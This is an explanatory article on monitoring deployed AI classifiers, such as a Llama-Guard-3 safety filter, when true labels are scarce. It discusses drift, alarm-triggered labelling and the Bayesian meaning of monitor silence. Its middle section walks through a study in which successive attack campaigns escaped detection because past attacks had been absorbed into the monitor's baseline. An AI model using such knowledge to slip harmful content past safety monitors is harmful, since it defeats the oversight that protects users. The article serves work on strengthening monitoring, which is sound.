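# What it means when a monitor of a deployed AI classifier raises no alarm

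## How deployed classifiers are monitored and where the labels come from

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories, such as emails into spam or genuine mail, card payments into fraudulent or legitimate, and a chatbot's answers into safe or unsafe. Its developers train it on cases that people have already labeled with the correct category, and they measure its error rate on other labeled cases before release. Once the classifier is in use, few new cases are labeled, so nobody finds out whether most of its decisions were right.

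The inputs to a deployed classifier change over time. Users ask about new things, fraudsters try new tricks, and suppliers alter data formats. Operators therefore keep measuring the system while it runs, although validated methods for doing so are still nascent, according to *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. One common tool is a monitor, a procedure that tracks the classifier's inputs, scores or internal states and raises an alarm when a chosen statistic moves too far. Such a monitor is appealing mainly because it can run without labels.

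Operators usually investigate a classifier only when its monitor raises an alarm, so without one they do not learn whether the classifier was working or the monitor missed a failure.

### One item, from verdict to repair

Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, built a monitored content-safety system. A user types a prompt into an application, a language model writes a response, and a safety classifier labels the pair safe or unsafe. The application then passes or blocks the pair based on that label. In their deployment experiments, the classifier was Llama-Guard-3, an off-the-shelf model. A label is correct if it agrees with the deployer's written policy. To check this, a human annotator or a second language model acting as judge has to apply the policy to the pair, which is feasible offline but impractical for every item of live traffic.

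Suppose the response breaks the policy but the classifier passes it. The pair is then an unflagged item, meaning a single case that the classifier passed as negative or safe. In Sandoval and Topcu's system, a small statistical model called a probe uses the classifier's internal state to estimate the probability that the verdict is correct. If the estimate is below one half, the system reverses the verdict. Otherwise the item goes through to the user.

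The probe's estimates also feed two sets of running counts, one for passed items and one for blocked items. The monitor compares these counts with the rates found on drift-free traffic and raises an alarm after a sustained increase. The mix of traffic that the monitor treats as normal is called its reference mixture. A monitor that tracked only the share of blocked items could miss an increase in harmful items that the classifier passes, because those items don't add to the block count.

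An alarm starts an audit, in which people or a trusted judge label a batch of cases. Sandoval and Topcu repaired the system by refitting the probe on the new labels. They allowed up to four attempts with 300 labels each, plus 300 labels set aside to check the result. They accepted a repair if, compared with before the drift, the share of harmful material caught fell by no more than five percentage points and the share of harmless material blocked rose by no more than five. If no repair passed, the last resort was to fine-tune the classifier (train it further).

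They ran this loop on 100 episodes, each a stretch of traffic containing one known or injected change. The repair succeeded in 79, and the median number of labels used per episode was 600. The data were recorded and the drift was simulated, so these figures may not hold for live traffic. But on live traffic, too, the loop would collect labels only through an audit, which would start only after an alarm.

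### Two sorts of error and two sorts of drift

A confusion matrix is a table that compares a classifier's predictions with the correct labels. Here is one for an imaginary spam filter tested on 1,000 emails.

| | Really spam | Really genuine |
|---|---|---|
| Filter marks as spam | 180 | 8 |
| Filter lets through | 20 | 792 |

The filter's sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of spam it catches, which here is 180 out of 200, or 0.9. Its errors are the 20 spam messages it left in the inbox and the 8 genuine messages it moved to the junk folder.

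Anyone who runs the filter can count the row totals (188 messages marked as spam and 812 let through) without labels. Splitting either row into its two cells requires labels, and the 20 misses are among the 812 messages that nobody has a particular reason to inspect.

Drift can make those 20 grow. Yu, Wang and Príncipe (2018), in *Request-and-Reverify*, describe a data stream by the joint distribution of inputs *x* and labels *y*, which factors into two parts:

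P(*x*, *y*) = P(*x*) · P(*y* | *x*)

Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of inputs, P(*x*), while the relation between input and true label, P(*y* | *x*), stays the same. In December the spam filter receives far more parcel notices than in June, but any given notice is just as likely to be fake. Concept drift is a change in that relation. Fraudsters start to copy a courier's standard notice word for word, so a text that was nearly always genuine in June is mostly fraudulent by December. Yu and colleagues use "concept drift" for both kinds of change, while *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 papers, keeps the two apart.

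Whether covariate shift does harm depends on how well the classifier handles the inputs that have become common. Concept drift is harder to detect without labels because the inputs may look the same as before.

The monitor has its own error rates. Monitor sensitivity is the probability that it raises an alarm within a stated horizon, given a harmful change of a stated size. The false-alarm rate is the probability that it raises an alarm within the same horizon when nothing harmful has changed. Monitor sensitivity is easy to confuse with classifier sensitivity, which is the proportion of harmful items the classifier detects rather than the proportion of harmful episodes that trigger an alarm. Neither sensitivity can be inferred from the other.

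### Why labels are scarce

The most obvious reason is cost, since somebody has to read each case and apply the rule. *Time to Retrain?* (2024), on detecting drift in production systems, calls labelling every data point unrealistic at the speed of real data streams. Tan (2025), writing from the card company American Express, describes the same difficulty with extremely large datasets in *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels*. A language model can label cases more cheaply, but it makes mistakes of its own. The judge that Sandoval and Topcu used agreed with human labels at a kappa of 0.838 on one dataset and 0.766 on the other (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). That is good agreement, but the judge's mistakes still add a second source of error to any estimate of how often the classifier fails.

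Labels also arrive late. A lender learns that a loan was bad when the borrower stops paying. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) simulates label delays for a mental health classifier that handles 300 cases a day. The simulated detector fires when precision, the share of positive verdicts that are correct, drops more than 5% below its baseline. With instant labels, it fired shortly after the decline began. A one-week delay made labels arrive four simulation steps late, a one-month delay 18 steps, and a one-year delay 219. Mental health outcomes take months to years to become known, and with delays that long the detector never fired within the simulated period.

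Some labels never arrive. *STUDD* (2021), which proposes a way to detect drift without labels, notes that even when labels do arrive, they often cover only part of the data. Medical records can contain something more harmful than a missing label. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (Adebamowo, Adebamowo and colleagues, 2026) points to records in which patients who were never tested are labeled negative. Anyone who reads such a label as an absence of disease will count a case the classifier missed as a correct verdict.

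An operator's own actions can also destroy labels. If a bank declines a payment because its classifier scored it as fraud, the customer never has a chance to dispute the payment or leave it undisputed, so the bank cannot observe whether the classifier was right. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 academic and practitioner sources and grouped all of these problems together as labels that "arrive late, never, or are removed by corrective action". Fifteen of the sources report the problem and eight address some aspect of it, mainly by substituting a proxy, a quantity that is easier to observe and should change when accuracy does.

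Input drift is the standard proxy, but a loose one. According to the same 2026 review, inputs can shift without any loss of accuracy, and a stable distribution does not guarantee that the model is still correct. Only two of the 94 sources monitored concept drift. Of the 78 that presented a monitoring approach or tool, nine evaluated it in live production and 45 gave no formal evaluation. Practitioners therefore rely heavily on proxies but have published little about how reliable those proxies are.

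### Labelling only after an alarm

When labels are expensive, operators can save money by running a monitor that needs no labels and obtaining true labels only after it raises an alarm. This is called alarm-triggered labelling. Yu and colleagues formalized it in 2018 as two statistical tests run in sequence.

In one of their two methods, the first test uses no labels. It tracks the classifier's uncertainty, measured as the distance between the class it predicts and the probabilities it assigns to all classes. When the running average of this uncertainty rises by more than chance would explain, the system requests labels for a window of cases on either side of the suspected change. The second test uses these labels to check whether a classifier trained on cases from one side of the window does unusually badly on cases from the other. If so, the system declares a drift and updates the classifier;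 if not, it discards the alarm and restarts the first test. On benchmark data, their methods used significantly fewer labels than DDM, a widely used detector that needs a label for every case, and outperformed it.

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the second test can reject false alarms but cannot recover a change that the first test missed, because the second test then never runs. If the first test responds to a real change with probability *s*₁, and the second then confirms it with probability *s*₂, the sensitivity of the whole procedure is *s*₁ · *s*₂, which can never exceed *s*₁. For example, if *s*₁ is 0.8 and *s*₂ is 0.95, the sensitivity is 0.76. Better auditors would raise *s*₂, but the sensitivity could not exceed 0.8.

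*McUDI* (2024), which studies models that predict failures in computer operations, argues that a batch in which the detector finds no drift resembles the training data, so labelling it for retraining costs money and adds no new information. This is a sensible rule of thumb for retraining, but it is circular as a reason not to check the classifier, because the claim that the batch resembles the training data comes from the same detector whose lack of an alarm is in question.

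Labelling cases only after an alarm still reduces the number of labels needed, which makes it attractive to an operator with a fixed budget. *Maintaining IoT Device Identification under Concept Drift via Budget-Aware Traffic Labeling* (2026) studies a similar procedure for a classifier that recognises household and office devices from their network traffic. The procedure labels only cases that do not conform to known behaviour. Labelling 2.66% of the deployed cases substantially improved performance, though not to the level of the best maintenance strategy in the comparison.

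However, the operator gets labels only from the stretches of traffic that looked unusual. Estimating the error rate for all traffic from those labels leads to verification bias, the error of treating cases with true labels as representative of all cases when they are not.

### Unflagged items and silent periods

"The system detected nothing" can mean that the classifier passed a single case (an unflagged item) or that the monitor raised no alarm over a stretch of traffic (a silent period). People often confuse the two, which matters because a silent period can contain any number of harmful unflagged items.

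A content filter that handles a million items a day, of which 10,000 are harmful, misses 1,000 harmful items daily if its sensitivity is 0.9. If it missed the same number each day while the operator was calibrating the monitor, those misses are part of the reference mixture, and the monitored statistic should not move. After a month without an alarm, 30,000 harmful items have reached users. The monitor has not malfunctioned, because it tests for a change in the traffic and the level of harm has not changed.

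Sandoval and Topcu's experiments include a real case of this. On WildGuardMix, one of their two datasets, the probe caught about 35% of the unsafe items that Llama-Guard-3 had passed. It missed the other 65% even before any drift was injected. A monitor calibrated on such traffic includes those misses in its baseline.

To rule out a high level of harm, an operator needs a clearance, which is a finding from labelled data that the classifier's error rate is below a stated limit. A period without alarms is not a clearance, however long it lasts.

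### Four states behind a silent period

Even on the narrower matter of change, silence is ambiguous. Four states of the world can produce it.

1. Nothing changed. The classifier errs as often as it did at calibration, however often that was.
2. Something changed harmlessly. The December parcel notices arrive, the filter sorts them as well as it sorts other mail, and the statistic stays under its threshold.
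3. Something harmful changed and the monitor missed it.
4. The monitor itself had stopped working.

The third state is not rare in experiments. *Who Drifted* (2026) tests monitors for pipelines in which language models grade other models' output, with a cheap grader for most cases and a stronger, more expensive one for the rest. The experiment used 60 random seeds and 1,200 steps, with a real change at step 300. Of the four settings for how often to consult the stronger grader, the lowest produced no alarm in any run, and the highest produced none in 53% of runs. Such a run is a censored episode, meaning that observation ended before any alarm, so only a lower limit on the time to alarm is known. The change was hard to detect, since 2% of runs raised no alarm even when the stronger grader judged every case, and a bigger change would presumably have produced fewer misses. Similarly, in *Causal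 Parametric Drift Simulation*, precision fell from 0.78 to below 0.70 while none of the label-free monitors gave a reliable signal.

The fourth state can arise when a data feed breaks and the monitor keeps reading old values, or when people turn the monitor off. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026), a study of false alarms under continuous monitoring, describes alarm fatigue, in which engineers who receive too many alerts begin to ignore or disable them. A monitor can also go out of date while it still works as designed. Naveed and colleagues warn in their 2026 review that as models, data and policies change, old baselines and thresholds may no longer represent acceptable behaviour.

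The alarm log looks the same in all four states, with no alarm recorded on any date. A routine check that the monitor is running would detect a crashed process, but not a stale feed or an obsolete threshold. Distinguishing a harmless change from a harmful one requires labels, and alarm-triggered labelling produces none while the monitor is silent.

Researchers and practitioners can read a log with no alarms in three ways. They can take it as evidence that no harmful change has occurred, if the monitor reliably caught such changes in tests. They can treat the traffic that raised no alarm as missing data, about which they can say little until someone labels a sample. Or they can conclude only that the classifier's error rate lies within a range, whose width depends on which assumptions they are willing to defend.

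## A study in which two attack campaigns raised no alarm

Sandoval and Topcu also ran several attacks in a row against their content-safety system, and two raised no alarm. The monitor had detected both kinds of attack in every earlier test. The researchers had assembled the traffic from recorded data, so they knew what they had injected and when, which an operator normally wouldn't know. Even so, they could not tell from the system's own records whether the two attacks did any harm.

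### What the monitor counts

Llama-Guard-3 can err by calling a violation safe or by calling a harmless item unsafe, so Sandoval and Topcu fitted one probe for "safe" verdicts and another for "unsafe" verdicts. Each probe is a logistic regression that multiplies the 4,096 numbers in Llama-Guard-3's final internal state by learned weights, adds up the results and converts the sum into a score, the estimated probability that the verdict is correct. They trained the probes on examples labeled under the deployer's policy and calibrated them on further examples, so that about nine in ten verdicts with a score of 0.9 should be right. On test data the scores were off by little more than one percentage point on average. They acknowledge that once traffic drifts, this accuracy is only an assumption until the next refit.

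The monitor keeps two counts for each verdict. The narrow count covers items that score below 0.5, whose verdicts the system reverses. The wide count covers all items that score below 0.95, so it also includes verdicts that are probably right but less certain than usual. Most of the monitor's sensitivity comes from the wide count.

The first 2,000 items of a stream establish the normal rate for each count. The monitor then keeps a running sum *S*, which it updates as new observations arrive:

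*S*(new) = max(0, *S*(old) + log(*L*₁ / *L*₀))

Here *L*₀ is the probability of the latest observation if events still occur at the normal rate, and *L*₁ is its probability if they occur at a specified higher rate. The test is designed to detect only increases in the rate. Low-scoring items raise the sum *S* and other items lower it, but never below zero. The effect of a short burst therefore fades, while a sustained increase accumulates until *S* crosses a threshold and triggers an alarm.

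Sandoval and Topcu chose the thresholds by replaying 4,000 simulated drift-free streams of 19,000 items each, accepting up to a 30% risk of a false alarm per stream. This lenient setting favours detection, so an overcautious threshold is unlikely to explain why neither campaign raised an alarm.

### One attack at a time

The researchers first tested detection on single campaigns. A campaign injects one category of harmful material, which they call a family, into ordinary traffic. They used ten families from WildGuardMix's categories, including fraud, violence, disinformation and material harm, and kept all ten out of the probes' initial training. In each run, the family's share of arriving items rose steadily to a cap of 0.30 over 19,000 items. They ran every family with ten random seeds.

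All 100 runs raised an alarm before the cap. The median attack share at the first alarm was 0.115, and the medians by family ranged from 0.063 to 0.158. Every first alarm came from the counts for passed items, as expected when harmful material gets past the classifier. Not all the injected material was harmful, and the rate at which violations got past the classifier ranged from 0.105 to 0.409 across families.

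The monitor also raised an alarm on 14 of 90 clean streams, a false-alarm rate of 0.156 with a 95% interval from 0.088 to 0.247. The interval is probably too narrow, because all 90 streams were random variations on a single composed stream. A simpler monitor, which compares the distribution of the classifier's confidence scores with a baseline, also detected all 100 campaigns and raised no false alarms on the clean streams. Its first alarm came slightly later, at a median attack share of 0.134.

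Fraud and material harm therefore each raised an alarm in all ten runs. They did so again in the 100 single-campaign repair episodes, which all began with an alarm and ended in a repair or an escalation to fine-tuning.

### Five chains of attacks

A deployed system has to withstand more than one attack, so Sandoval and Topcu built five chains of attack campaigns. Each chain ran campaigns from different families one after another on the same deployment. After each accepted repair, they recalibrated the monitor and started the next campaign. A chain ended when a repair failed or a campaign raised no alarm.

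| Campaigns repaired, in order | Final campaign | How the chain ended | Earlier attack material in the reference mixture | Labels used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four families, the last of them stereotypes | Fraud | No alarm | 0.544 | 2,700 |
| Disinformation, fraud, violence | Material harm | No alarm | 0.425 | 1,800 |
| Toxic language, defamation, material harm | Violence | Escalated to fine-tuning | 0.383 | 3,300 |
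| Material harm, sensitive information | Fraud | Escalated to fine-tuning | 0.316 | 3,000 |
| None | Stereotypes | Escalated to fine-tuning | 0.000 | 1,500 |

The chains contain 17 campaigns. The system repaired 12 and escalated three. The remaining two raised no alarm and are censored episodes.

Both families raised alarms when they came earlier in a chain. Fraud raised an alarm when it came second in one chain and third in another, but not when it came fifth. Material harm raised an alarm when it came first and third, but not when it came fourth. Coming late in a chain doesn't alone explain the missing alarms, because violence came fourth in its chain and raised one.

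### How past attacks became part of normal traffic

Each accepted repair changed what the monitor treated as normal. The procedure had five steps:

1. A campaign raises an alarm, and the system records the mix of traffic at that moment.
2. Auditors label items drawn in the same proportions, and the system refits the probe on them.
3. If the refitted probe passes the acceptance check, the system adds the campaign's family to the reference mixture at the rate at which the alarm fired.
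4. The monitor recomputes its normal rates and thresholds on a fresh sample from this new mixture.
5. The next campaign begins, and the monitor compares it with traffic that already contains the earlier attacks.

By the time the fraud campaign began, four repairs in the longest chain had raised the attack share of the reference mixture of "normal" traffic to 54.4%. Each repair added an average of 13.6 percentage points.

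Operators have good reason to update the baseline after a repair, because if an attack continues, a monitor with the old baseline will keep raising alarms about a problem they have already dealt with. Even a small mismatch between the baseline and current traffic can trigger alarms. Sandoval and Topcu also tried a monitor based on ATC, an existing method for estimating accuracy from confidence scores. The share of low-confidence items was 0.061 in its calibration data and 0.073 in the clean test traffic, and the monitor raised an alarm on all 90 clean streams.

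The cost of updating is that a new attack stands out less. Suppose that a new campaign makes up a share *a* of passed items, that a fraction *h* of its items score low enough to count as events, and that the fraction in the reference mixture is *b*. The event rate then becomes (1 − *a*)*b* + *ah*, so it rises by

*a*(*h* − *b*)

Earlier attacks raise *b* and shrink this difference. In a hypothetical example, 4% of ordinary items count as events, compared with 30% of items from earlier attacks and 20% of items from the new one.

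| Reference mixture | Normal event rate | With the new attack at 10% of traffic | With the new attack at 30% of traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic only | 4.0% | 5.6% | 8.8% |
| Half ordinary, half earlier attacks | 17.0% | 17.3% | 17.9% |

By the time it reaches the cap, the new attack more than doubles the event rate against ordinary traffic, but it raises the rate by less than one percentage point against the mixed baseline. That small rise is even harder to distinguish from chance because random variation is larger at an event rate of 17% than at 4%.

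Other monitors lose sensitivity in a similar way. *From Admission to Invariants* (2026), a study of AI agents that act under delegated authority, tested an anomaly detector whose baseline was continually updated with recent behaviour. When the agents' use of tools drifted, the anomaly score rose to 0.388 and then fell to 0.270 within about 40 steps, because the drifted behaviour had entered the baseline. The paper's term for this is reference contamination. That detector updated its baseline automatically, whereas Sandoval and Topcu's monitor did so only after labels had supported a repair. This label check confirms that the probe handles the last attack, but it does not keep the monitor sensitive to the next one.

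*Where Does Detection Fail?* (2026), a study of industrial control systems, found that selectively updating the baseline scored 0.058 higher than never updating it and 0.050 higher than always updating it.

### Hidden harm or handled harm

Sandoval and Topcu say the monitor raised no alarm because the two campaigns arrived in mixtures that already contained earlier attack families, where the new attack did not change the monitored counts. This explains the missing alarm but not what happened to the harmful items. They may have reached users, hidden by the raised baseline, or the probe may already have been catching them after several rounds of refitting.

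The pattern across the chains fits concealment. Of the five final campaigns, the two that raised no alarm were compared against the baseline mixtures with the most attack material. If the baseline had no effect on whether an alarm was raised, this would happen by chance one time in ten, so the evidence is suggestive but weak. The repairs also left Llama-Guard-3 unchanged. It would have passed the same fraud items whether their campaign came first or fifth, and only the probe could have stopped them.

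In the single-campaign episodes, the system repaired fraud in all ten cases, nine of them on the first audit, and material harm in nine out of ten. These results are part of the case that the probe was capable. Labels from earlier attacks could also have taught the probe features that carry over to a new family.

However, the measured benefit of a repair was small. Across the 79 successful single-campaign repairs, the median change in recall was 1.4 percentage points, and recall improved in only 44. The acceptance check required only that performance stay within five points of the standard, so a "repaired" probe could be much the same as the one before it. If refitting on a family's own labels added so little, there is not much reason to expect a large benefit for a family the probe had never seen.

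The standard could also fall with each repair, because the new probe's measured performance became the standard for the next campaign. With a tolerance of five points each time, four successive repairs could in principle lower recall by 20 points without failing a check. Nothing suggests that recall fell that far, but four accepted repairs do not establish that the system still performed as it had at the start.

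In one of the other chains, fraud arrived third, after two accepted repairs, and raised an alarm. The system failed to repair it in four attempts, so the earlier refitting had evidently not made fraud easy to handle there. This evidence is weak, because the acceptance check used only 300 labels and its recall estimates had a standard error of three to seven points. When Sandoval and Topcu re-examined a failed disinformation episode using 2,820 items, the probe that had failed on 300 labels passed.

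The event counts don't show whether the probe was catching the fraud. A low score on a passed item may mean that the system is about to block it, so a probe that catches more fraud produces more events. In the imaginary example, 20% of the new attack's items count as events. The total would be the same whether those were harmful items, correctly reversed, or harmless items with middling scores while the harmful ones went through. A refitted probe might lower the wide count by scoring harmless items more confidently, but successful blocking alone would not keep the counts steady. Even if the probe was catching the fraud, the raised baseline probably explains why no alarm followed.

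The raised baseline is therefore the better explanation for why the monitor raised no alarm, although the campaigns might never have pushed the system outside its tolerance, with or without refitting. The raised baseline does not show how much harm got through. Recall is a proportion, so it can hold steady while the number of harmful items that reach users grows with the size of the attack.

### Whether anyone could have checked

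Sandoval and Topcu acknowledge that a campaign without an alarm triggers no audit and yields no labels, so "harmlessness cannot be confirmed". This is correct for an operator who labels only after alarms.

The researchers were in a better position because they had built the streams from a labeled dataset. They must also have had judge labels for the injected items, since they needed them to calculate how often each family's violations got past the classifier. They should therefore have been able to score the two campaigns that raised no alarm afterwards, by running the final probe over the fraud and material-harm items, comparing its decisions with the labels, and checking whether recall and over-blocking stayed within tolerance. This would not have interfered with the experiment, because the labels could have stayed hidden from the monitor until the chain had ended.

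The study reports no such score. An outside researcher could try to produce one, since the code, the judge's labels and scripts for rebuilding the evaluation data have been released. The released labels may not cover the attack items, because the main labelling run of 11,708 items drew on a pool that excluded the attack families. The dataset's human labels could be used instead. The judge agreed with them on 93% of the WildGuardMix items it labelled, though agreement on attack items could be lower.

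Such a check would need far more than 300 items per campaign, because the acceptance check was very noisy at that size. Until someone runs it, the two campaigns that raised no alarm could count as either successes or failures for the system, so the results from all 17 campaigns give only a range for how often it succeeded.

### How far the result extends

Two campaigns that raised no alarm, in five chains, show that a monitor can miss an attack family it had always detected, but they are not enough to estimate how often this happens. The 17 campaigns are not independent, since each one inherited the probe and the baseline left by those before it. The attack share and the number of refits also rose together, so their effects can't be separated. A better experiment would vary one while holding the other fixed, for example by refitting the probe four times but leaving the monitor's baseline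 unchanged.

Every chain used one classifier, Llama-Guard-3, on single-turn English exchanges. The study simulated drift by injecting one dataset category at a time on a fixed schedule. Real attackers may combine methods, stop and return, or change their wording once the system starts to block them.

Live traffic could make the baseline problem worse. In the chains, earlier attack families stayed in the traffic after the repair, so the raised baseline matched the traffic. Real attacks often end, and in the imaginary example the event rate would then fall back to 4% while the monitor's baseline stayed at 17%. A new attack could more than double the rate, to 8.8%, and a test only for increases above 17% would raise no alarm.

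## The view that silence from a tested monitor is evidence of safety

The developers of label-free monitors can accept that a monitor sometimes misses an attack, as Sandoval and Topcu's did twice. They argue that if tests show a monitor would probably have raised an alarm after a harmful change, then a month without an alarm makes such a change less likely. Labels are scarce, whereas a label-free monitor checks every item as it arrives, so an operator who ignores that month discards the only evidence about most of the traffic. Doctors reason the same way from a negative result on an imperfect blood test.

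The reasoning is valid. How much reassurance it gives depends on the monitor's sensitivity and its false-alarm rate.

### How one silent period changes the odds

Suppose that a monitor has sensitivity *s* to a harmful change of a given size, and a false-alarm rate *f*. It stays silent with probability 1 − *s* if the change has happened, and with probability 1 − *f* if nothing harmful has changed. By Bayes' theorem,

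odds of harm after silence = odds of harm before × (1 − *s*) / (1 − *f*)

The likelihood ratio of silence is the probability that the monitor raises no alarm when a harmful change has occurred, divided by the probability that it raises no alarm when none has. If the ratio is near 0, silence is strong evidence against a harmful change, and if it is 1, silence is no evidence at all.

Suppose an operator thinks there is a 10% chance of a harmful change during the period, or odds of 1 to 9. Suppose also that the false-alarm rate is 0.156, as Sandoval and Topcu measured on clean streams.

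| Monitor sensitivity | Likelihood ratio of silence | Probability of harm after silence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.12 | 1.3% |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 6.2% |
| 0.156 | 1.00 | 10.0% |
| 0 | 1.18 | 11.6% |

Silence from the most sensitive monitor cuts the probability of harm to about an eighth of what it was, while silence from one that catches half of all harmful changes reduces it by less than half. Sandoval and Topcu's monitor raised an alarm in all 100 test runs. If those runs were independent, its sensitivity would be at least 0.97 with 95% confidence, and its silence would lower the 10% probability of harm to 0.4% or less.

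The bottom row is correct, though it may look like a mistake, because silence is evidence of harm whenever sensitivity is below the false-alarm rate. This can happen when a monitor raises an alarm only when a count increases and the harmful material lowers that count, which stops the usual false alarms. A crashed monitor never raises an alarm, so *s* and *f* are both zero, the ratio is 1 and the probability of harm stays at 10%.

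The starting probability matters as much as the ratio. If an operator had good reason to expect an attack and put the chance at 50%, that chance would still be 10.6% after the monitor with a sensitivity of 0.9 raised no alarm.

The ratio can be multiplied again for each further silent period only if the monitor gets a fresh, independent chance to catch the same change each time. On that assumption, four silent weeks from the monitor with a sensitivity of 0.5 would reduce the probability from 10% to 1.4%, almost as low as after one silent week from the best monitor in the table. But suppose that half of all harmful changes always trigger an alarm and the other half don't affect the monitored statistic. One silent week then lowers the probability to 5.3%, because it rules out the first half, and a hundred more silent weeks don't lower it further. The range of harmful changes to which a monitor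 responds therefore matters more than how long it has been silent.

### How veterinarians show that a disease is absent

Veterinary epidemiologists have developed this kind of reasoning furthest, because countries that trade in livestock need to show their herds are free of certain infections. Nobody can test every animal, and no test is perfect. Meletis, Conrady and colleagues describe the task as "quantifying the evidence of absence from the absence of evidence" in *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* (2024).

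The first step is to choose a design prevalence, a low level that the infection would at least reach if it were present. The second is to work out how likely the surveillance was to find it at that level. Let *p* be the design prevalence, *s* the sensitivity of the test on one infected animal, and *n* the number of animals, picked at random. Each animal has a probability *s*·*p* of being infected and testing positive, so all *n* come back negative with probability (1 − *s*·*p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one positive is

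1 − (1 − *s*·*p*)ⁿ

With a test sensitivity of 0.8, a design prevalence of 1% and 300 animals, the probability of detecting the infection is 1 − 0.992³⁰⁰, or about 0.91. If all 300 tests are negative, either the infection is absent, or its prevalence is below 1%, or the survey missed it, as about 9% of such surveys would at 1% prevalence.

The 0.91 is the sensitivity of the whole surveillance system, and it replaces *s* in the likelihood ratio. The false-alarm rate is usually assumed to be zero in these calculations. *Combining information from surveys of several species* makes that assumption when estimating the probability that Sweden, Finland and mainland Norway were free of the tapeworm *Echinococcus multilocularis*, because the surveillance includes follow-up tests of any doubtful positive. The ratio is then 0.09, and a 10% prior probability of infection at or above the design prevalence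 falls to 1%. For a classifier, alarm-triggered labelling serves as the follow-up test. If audits reliably dismiss false alarms, a period with no confirmed alarm has a likelihood ratio of 1 − *s*.

The design prevalence has to come from outside the statistics. At 0.1% instead of 1%, the same 300 tests would find the infection only 21% of the time, and it would take about 3,000 tests to get back to 91%. *Evaluation of the cost-effectiveness of bovine brucellosis surveillance in a disease-free country* started from a legal limit. A country keeps its official status only if at least 99.8% of herds are free of the disease, so the study examined design prevalences of 0.1%, 0.05% and 0.02% of herds, all below the 0.2% limit. An operator of a content filter could likewise decide what rate of missed harmful items would be intolerable, and then ask how likely the monitor was to raise an alarm at that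 rate.

Real surveillance rarely relies on one random sample. Meletis and colleagues note that animals differ in their risk of infection and their chance of being tested, and that evidence comes from several programmes at once. The standard tool for this is the scenario tree, which Martin, Cameron and Greiner presented in 2007 in *Demonstrating freedom from disease using multiple complex data sources*. For each source of evidence, the analyst breaks the path from "the population is infected" to "a test comes back positive" into branches, such as which kind of herd has the infection and whether the test detects it. Multiplying probabilities along the branches gives the sensitivity of that source. Two independent sources with sensitivities of 0.6 and 0.7 would both miss the infection with probability 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12, so their combined sensitivity would be 0.88. An operator could likewise combine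 a drift monitor with user complaints and occasional spot checks, provided they don't all miss the same things.

Silence from a tested monitor does not prove safety. According to *Evaluation of the application of Slovenia*, an assessment of the sheep and goat disease scrapie, absolute proof of freedom from the disease is not possible, and European Union rules now describe countries as having a "negligible risk" of classical scrapie rather than as free of it.

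The analogy is imperfect because each of the 300 animals is tested for the disease itself, while a label-free monitor doesn't check the verdict on any item. It looks for a statistical trace that harm might leave in the traffic. Even if it processes a million items, an operator can't use a million as *n* in the formula. An audit of 300 randomly chosen items would be the equivalent of testing 300 animals. The monitor counts as a single source of evidence with its own sensitivity, which somebody has to measure.

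### A sequential test that uses labels

The best-founded monitors for harmful change, rather than any change, build on *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2022). The paper's test compares the classifier's risk (its average loss, for example its error rate) in use with its risk on source data, meaning data like its training data. The test needs true labels for at least some cases, although the labels may arrive late.

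1. Before deployment, the operator uses labeled source cases to compute an upper bound on the source risk, which the true value exceeds only with small probability.
2. The operator chooses a tolerance, the increase in risk that is acceptable.
3. As labels arrive, the test computes a lower bound on the current risk.
4. It raises an alarm when the lower bound on current risk exceeds the upper bound on source risk plus the tolerance.

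In one simulation, Podkopaev and Ramdas used 1,000 source cases and a tolerance of five percentage points. With that many cases, the upper bound was about 2.5 points above the measured error rate. If the measured rate were 10%, the monitor would raise an alarm once the data showed with confidence that the current rate was above 17.5%. The rule is designed to ignore harmless drift, but an increase from 10% to 17% would also raise no alarm, however long it lasted.

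The lower bound has to hold at every moment because the operator checks it continually. An ordinary confidence bound is valid for one check of a fixed-size sample, and an operator who rechecks it after every new case will eventually see it fail by chance. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated streams of up to 1,000 observations with a permitted error rate of 10%. Under continuous checking, the ordinary bound's error rate soon exceeded 10%, while their time-uniform bound stayed within the limit. Because their bound holds at every moment, the probability that their test ever raises a false alarm is at most a chosen level δ. The proof assumes only that the loss is bounded and the observations are independent, so the data may keep drifting in any way.

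The first experiment tested the method on handwritten digits with several kinds of image corruption, running each condition 50 times. Clean digits caused no apparent loss of performance. Only moving the digits within the frame consistently pushed the error past the threshold, though this is arguably the mildest corruption to a human reader. A second experiment added three levels of fog to photographs, and only the thickest was consistently harmful. A monitor that reacted to any change in the images could not have distinguished the consistently harmful changes from the others.

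The source bound also stays fixed, so past attacks can't become part of the baseline as they did in Sandoval and Topcu's chains. However, when the data drift, the test tracks the average risk since monitoring began, so a long good record can hide a recent rise in risk. Suppose a classifier has an error rate of 10% over 10,000 labeled cases, and the rate then jumps to 30%. It takes another 6,000 cases for the average to reach 17.5%, and the alarm comes later still. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a remedy, which is to start a new test at every time point and raise an alarm when any of the tests does. This weakens the protection against false alarms, because it guarantees only that the average time to a false alarm is at least 1/δ observations, which is 20 when δ = 0.05.

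### Replacing labels with predicted errors

In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) adapted this test for operators who have no labels from live traffic. They trained a second model, an error estimator, to predict the size of the main model's error on each input. The simplest approach, using the predicted errors in place of the true ones in Podkopaev and Ramdas's rule, worked poorly because the estimators were inaccurate. The version they recommend requires only that the estimator can roughly separate high-error cases from the rest.

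Using labeled source data, they choose one cut-off on the true error, which defines a high-error case, and another on the predicted error, above which the estimator selects a case. They look for the pair of cut-offs that catches the most high-error cases while keeping wrong selections below 20% of all selections. In use, the monitor relies on an inequality:

share of high-error cases ≥ share selected − share selected wrongly

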